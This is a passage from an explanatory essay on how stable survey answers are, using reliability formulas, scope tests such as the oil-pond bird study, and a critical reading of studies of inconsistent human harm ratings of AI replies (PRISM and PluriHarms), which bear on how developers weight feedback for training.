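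Averaging helps because random errors in different answers partly cancel out. If each question has a reliability of R and all of them measure the same attitude, the reliability of an average of k questions is:

k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

If a single question has a reliability (R) of 0.4, the average of five questions has a reliability of 0.77 and the average of ten has 0.87. If the underlying attitude doesn't change, these are also the correlations between two waves.

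This is strong evidence that most people have stable leanings on broad subjects, but it doesn't show that they have an opinion on each question. A person who generally distrusts government could guess at half of the ten items and still get a similar average next year. On an unfamiliar topic such as carbon capture, ten questions might also produce a very stable score that mostly reflects how people feel about oil companies. Researchers can check this by testing whether the score predicts opinions on carbon capture any better than a few questions about oil companies do.

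### Do the errors cancel out?

Even if many respondents guess, the overall result could still be right. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued in *The Rational Public* (1992) that random errors largely cancel out across a large sample, so public opinion as a whole is more stable and sensible than most individual answers.

Fair coin-flipping leaves the majority on the same side but shrinks its lead. In the first example, people with fixed opinions favoured the policy by 70% to 30%, a lead of 40 points, and the coin-flippers reduced the lead to 24. Coin-flipping can also create differences between groups whose opinion-holders agree. Suppose 70% of opinion-holders in each of two towns are in favour, but 20% of residents are guessing in the first town and 60% in the second. Support will be 66% in the first town and 58% in the second.

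Biased guesses don't cancel out at all. If only one guesser in five says yes in the first example, total support falls to 50% and the majority disappears. Guesses about unfamiliar bills are often biased in one direction, so aggregation works best on familiar issues, where researchers need it less.

### Repetition, rewording and reversal

The simplest way to test whether a person's answers are stable is to repeat some questions. People may remember what they said if the repeat comes too soon, or may really have changed their minds if it comes too late. For people rating AI outputs, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

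Raw agreement can be misleading. A rater who labels 90% of replies harmless without reading them will match their own earlier label 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Researchers can correct for this:

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

If this rater's labels match 82% of the time, the corrected figure is 0, and if they match 91% of the time, it is 0.5. Ghafouri and colleagues want at least 15 to 20 repeats for each rater, but with 20 repeats, a rater whose true agreement is 80% could easily score anywhere from about 60% to 100%. Twenty repeats are therefore enough to find someone who answers at random on a task with many options, but not to rank ordinary raters.

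Researchers can also ask the same question in different words. A split-ballot experiment, which gives each wording to a different group, shows only whether the average answer changes. Giving both wordings to the same people, some time apart, also shows how many of them change their answers.

Wordings that mean the same thing are hard to find. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent, but reject a pair in which one version asks about accuracy and the other about accuracy and completeness. They also accept "harmful" and "dangerous" as equivalent, which is doubtful because an insult can be harmful without being dangerous. A rater who reads both questions carefully could therefore score an insult differently on each.

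Reversing the order of a pairwise comparison means showing the same two replies again with their positions swapped. A rater with a firm preference will choose the same reply both times. One who chooses at random will do so half the time, and one who always picks the reply on the left will never do so. Agreement well below 50% therefore suggests that the rater is choosing by position. Repeating the pair in its original order would miss this, because a rater who always picks the left reply would seem perfectly consistent.

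### Does the answer follow the content?

People can also give consistent answers because they ignore the question. A scope test checks for this by changing something that ought to affect the answer. Economists developed it for contingent valuation, a method of pricing things nobody sells by asking people what they would pay for them.

In the best-known example, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans in the early 1990s what they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. Separate groups read that the plan would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. On average they offered $80, $78 and $88, so saving a hundred times as many birds raised the average by only a tenth.

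One explanation is that people were paying for the satisfaction of helping birds, or giving what they would normally give to a good cause, so the number of birds hardly affected their answers. Another is that the questionnaire made the numbers look alike by describing them as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population. The study also had funding from Exxon, which had good reason to want such surveys discredited after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Richard Carson later reviewed many scope tests and found that people usually did offer more money for a larger benefit, though the increase was often smaller than critics thought reasonable.

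A person who would offer $80 for any number of birds, this year and next, passes every test that repeats or rewords the question. A scope test, which changes the number of birds, can reveal that the answer doesn't depend on it. However, researchers can usually say which way an answer should move but not how far. For example, nobody knows how much more 200,000 birds should be worth to someone than 20,000.

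To test ratings of AI outputs, a developer could make a second version of a reply about medicines, with ten times the correct dose. Different raters should see the two versions, since anyone who saw both would notice the change. If the scores are the same, the raters are judging something other than whether the advice is safe. A smaller change, such as leaving out a side effect, would show how serious an error has to be before raters lower their scores.

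### Reading the question differently

Someone can pass all these tests while interpreting the question differently from everyone else. Raters who understand "helpful" differently, as in the sedative example, can each give the same scores a week later or when the replies are reordered, and can each change their scores when the content changes in ways that matter to them. Psychologists say that a question lacks measurement invariance when it measures different things in different groups.

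*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a study of harm ratings, shows how easily this can happen. The researchers had 100 people rate the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They gave raters a question about the weather as an example of 0 and one about trafficking children as an example of 100, and told them to use their own values and judgment for the rest. One person might rate the requester's intentions, and another the damage that a good answer could do. The first would consistently give a novelist's question about poisons a low score, and the second would consistently give it a high one.

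Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, while more educated people gave lower ones. These groups may disagree with others about how bad certain things are, or they may use the word "harmful" differently. If the disagreement is about values, the developer can represent both views or adapt the system to each user, but if people read the word differently, the developer needs a better question.

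Researchers can look for different readings of a question by comparing people from two groups who gave similar answers overall. Suppose two groups of raters have the same average on 20 kinds of harmful request, but 70% of one group and 40% of the other call requests for insults harmful. The gap suggests that insults fit one group's idea of harm better than the other's. It could still reflect a real difference in how much they mind insults, so researchers would need to interview some people from each group about how they understood the question.

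### Inconsistent ratings of AI systems

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two existing sets of ratings, PluriHarms and PRISM. In PRISM, people from many countries talked to AI models and scored the replies. The researchers used software to find similar requests that the same person had rated, and counted two ratings as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart.

By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, the software matched users' requests, not the replies they were scoring, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same reply. In the other 71, people may have given different scores because one reply was better. An appendix gives a rate of 54.9% for PRISM, based on many more pairs and the same similarity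 threshold. It does not explain the difference.

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of these pairs, one request was more harmful than the other. In one such pair, one request asked about the grades a school keeps, and the other about pupils' personal details in general. By the definitions in their appendix, raters scored the more harmful request over 15 points higher in about 106 cases. These should account for nearly half of the 240 "inconsistencies", even though the raters responded as the researchers expected.

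The researchers considered the two wordings in each of the other three pairs to be the same request. On these, 16.7% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart.

| Request | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Ratings over 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
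| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The app's average scores under the two wordings are almost identical, so a split-ballot experiment would have found no effect of wording, even though more than a fifth of raters changed their score by over 30 points. Scores for the reactor request fell by 15 points on average, and one person rated it 100 under one wording and 0 under the other.

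Some of these raters may have noticed real differences. One version of the question about the app ruled out exploiting the weaknesses, while the other asked for detailed steps. Li and colleagues had an AI model write 11 versions of each original request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two of them, so similar requests in their collection may have been written to differ in harm. The 16.7% is better read as a rough upper estimate for these three pairs than as a general rate. A follow-up survey had only 15 participants and two pairs, so it doesn't settle the matter.

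### The same reply, rated twice

In 44 cases in PRISM, one person gave different scores to the same reply from the same model to the same request. One person gave a friendly answer to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. Another gave scores of 89 and then 15 to an accurate explanation of whether one may bury a geocache.

These cases show that large contradictions occur, but we can't tell how often, because Ghafouri and colleagues chose cases where the scores were at least 15 points apart and don't say how many identical replies received similar scores. The setting could also differ between ratings. People in PRISM often compared replies from several models, and a plain greeting may deserve a lower score beside a better reply. Some requests, such as "Do you want to change the topic?", depended on the earlier conversation.

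The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as signs of confusion or careless reading, and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion. They based this partly on whether they could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like were therefore non-attitudes almost by definition. The researchers acknowledge that other people might classify the cases differently, and that a pure guess can look exactly like a very unstable preference.

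The examples are still useful for deciding what to ask. Few people have a reason to score one polite greeting at 60 and another at 70. For such replies, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking only whether the reply is acceptable, which gives raters fewer chances to invent a distinction.

### Removing inconsistent raters

To see whether inconsistency affects the overall result, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each rater in PluriHarms an inconsistency score. The score is how much the person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, divided by how much they varied across random sets of requests. A low score means that the person rated requests on the same theme similarly. The score doesn't show whether someone would rate the same request the same way twice, because the requests within a theme differed, and some were meant to be much more harmful than others.

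Raters with below-average variation by this measure gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency, but the scale's upper limit may explain part of the difference. Suppose a strict rater gives three requests about self-harm 90, 95 and 100, and a lenient one gives them 40, 65 and 90. They agree on the order, and the lenient rater may be drawing finer distinctions, but the strict rater looks more consistent because ratings stop at 100. Dividing by each person's general variation corrects for people who use little of the scale, but not for ratings that crowd together at the top in the most harmful themes.

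The main reported result is that removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. According to the appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts changed when the researchers used only the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when they used only the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure seems to combine both counts, but removing the less consistent half changed only 17 verdicts, or about 11%.

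Some of those changes could be due to chance, since each verdict came from five raters. If 55% of all raters consider a request harmful, a random group of five will reach the opposite verdict about 41% of the time. The researchers repeated the draw many times, which helps, but they don't report how many verdicts change when a random half of the raters is removed. Li and colleagues also deliberately filled their collection with borderline requests, on which verdicts change most easily.

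Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, so, as they say, it is still an open question whether the filter would have produced a better AI system. Their evidence is stronger for including repeated and reworded items in new collections of ratings than for removing people from old ones.

### What to do with unstable answers

Suppose 1,000 people judge a proposed rule for an AI system and are later asked again. Six hundred give the same answer both times, and 70% of them support the rule. The other 400 change their answers, and an average of 40% of them support it across the two rounds, so average support among all 1,000 is 58%.

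Excluding the unstable group raises support to 70%. Exclusion makes sense when the answers are clearly guesses, as with an invented bill, but it favours people with firm views, who may have thought hard about the subject or may just apply one rule to everything. A rater who scores every reply 100 is consistent, so developers who exclude people for inconsistency should also exclude those who fail a scope test. If raters learn that they lose work for being inconsistent, some will adopt simple rules they can remember, and their answers will become more stable but no more accurate. Exclusion can also remove a whole point of view, as it would in PluriHarms if the lenient raters really think fewer things are harmful.

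Giving unstable answers less weight is a compromise. If each counts half as much as a stable one, support in the example is 62.5%. This keeps everyone in the result and suits answers that contain some information. However, whoever chooses the weight can produce any result between 58% and 70%. A weight based on 20 repeats per person will also be very imprecise.

Researchers can instead explain the subject and ask again, which is the best remedy when people wavered because they didn't know what the rule would do. But this gives influence to whoever writes the explanation and to people who find it easy to follow. Explaining won't help with a question about a greeting, where there is nothing more to know, or with someone who understands both sides and is still torn.

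When answers depend on the wording, a developer who needs one number for training can average over several versions of the question. This treats everyone's answers equally and reduces the influence of any one phrase. But it lets whoever picks the versions sway the result, since three sympathetic wordings and one hostile one will produce a sympathetic average. It also hides how unstable the answers are. An average harm rating of 72 for the reactor request would not show that almost a quarter of raters had changed their score by more than 30 points.

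Reporting a range, with the result under each wording, shows readers that the results disagree and leaves the decision to them. It often helps supporters of the status quo, because they can say that the public has not made up its mind.

An AI developer can do something similar by treating a pair of replies as a tie whenever raters' preference between them changes with the wording. Training then does not push the system toward either reply, so it mostly keeps its existing tendency. That tendency came from earlier data and raters, whose answers may have been no more stable.
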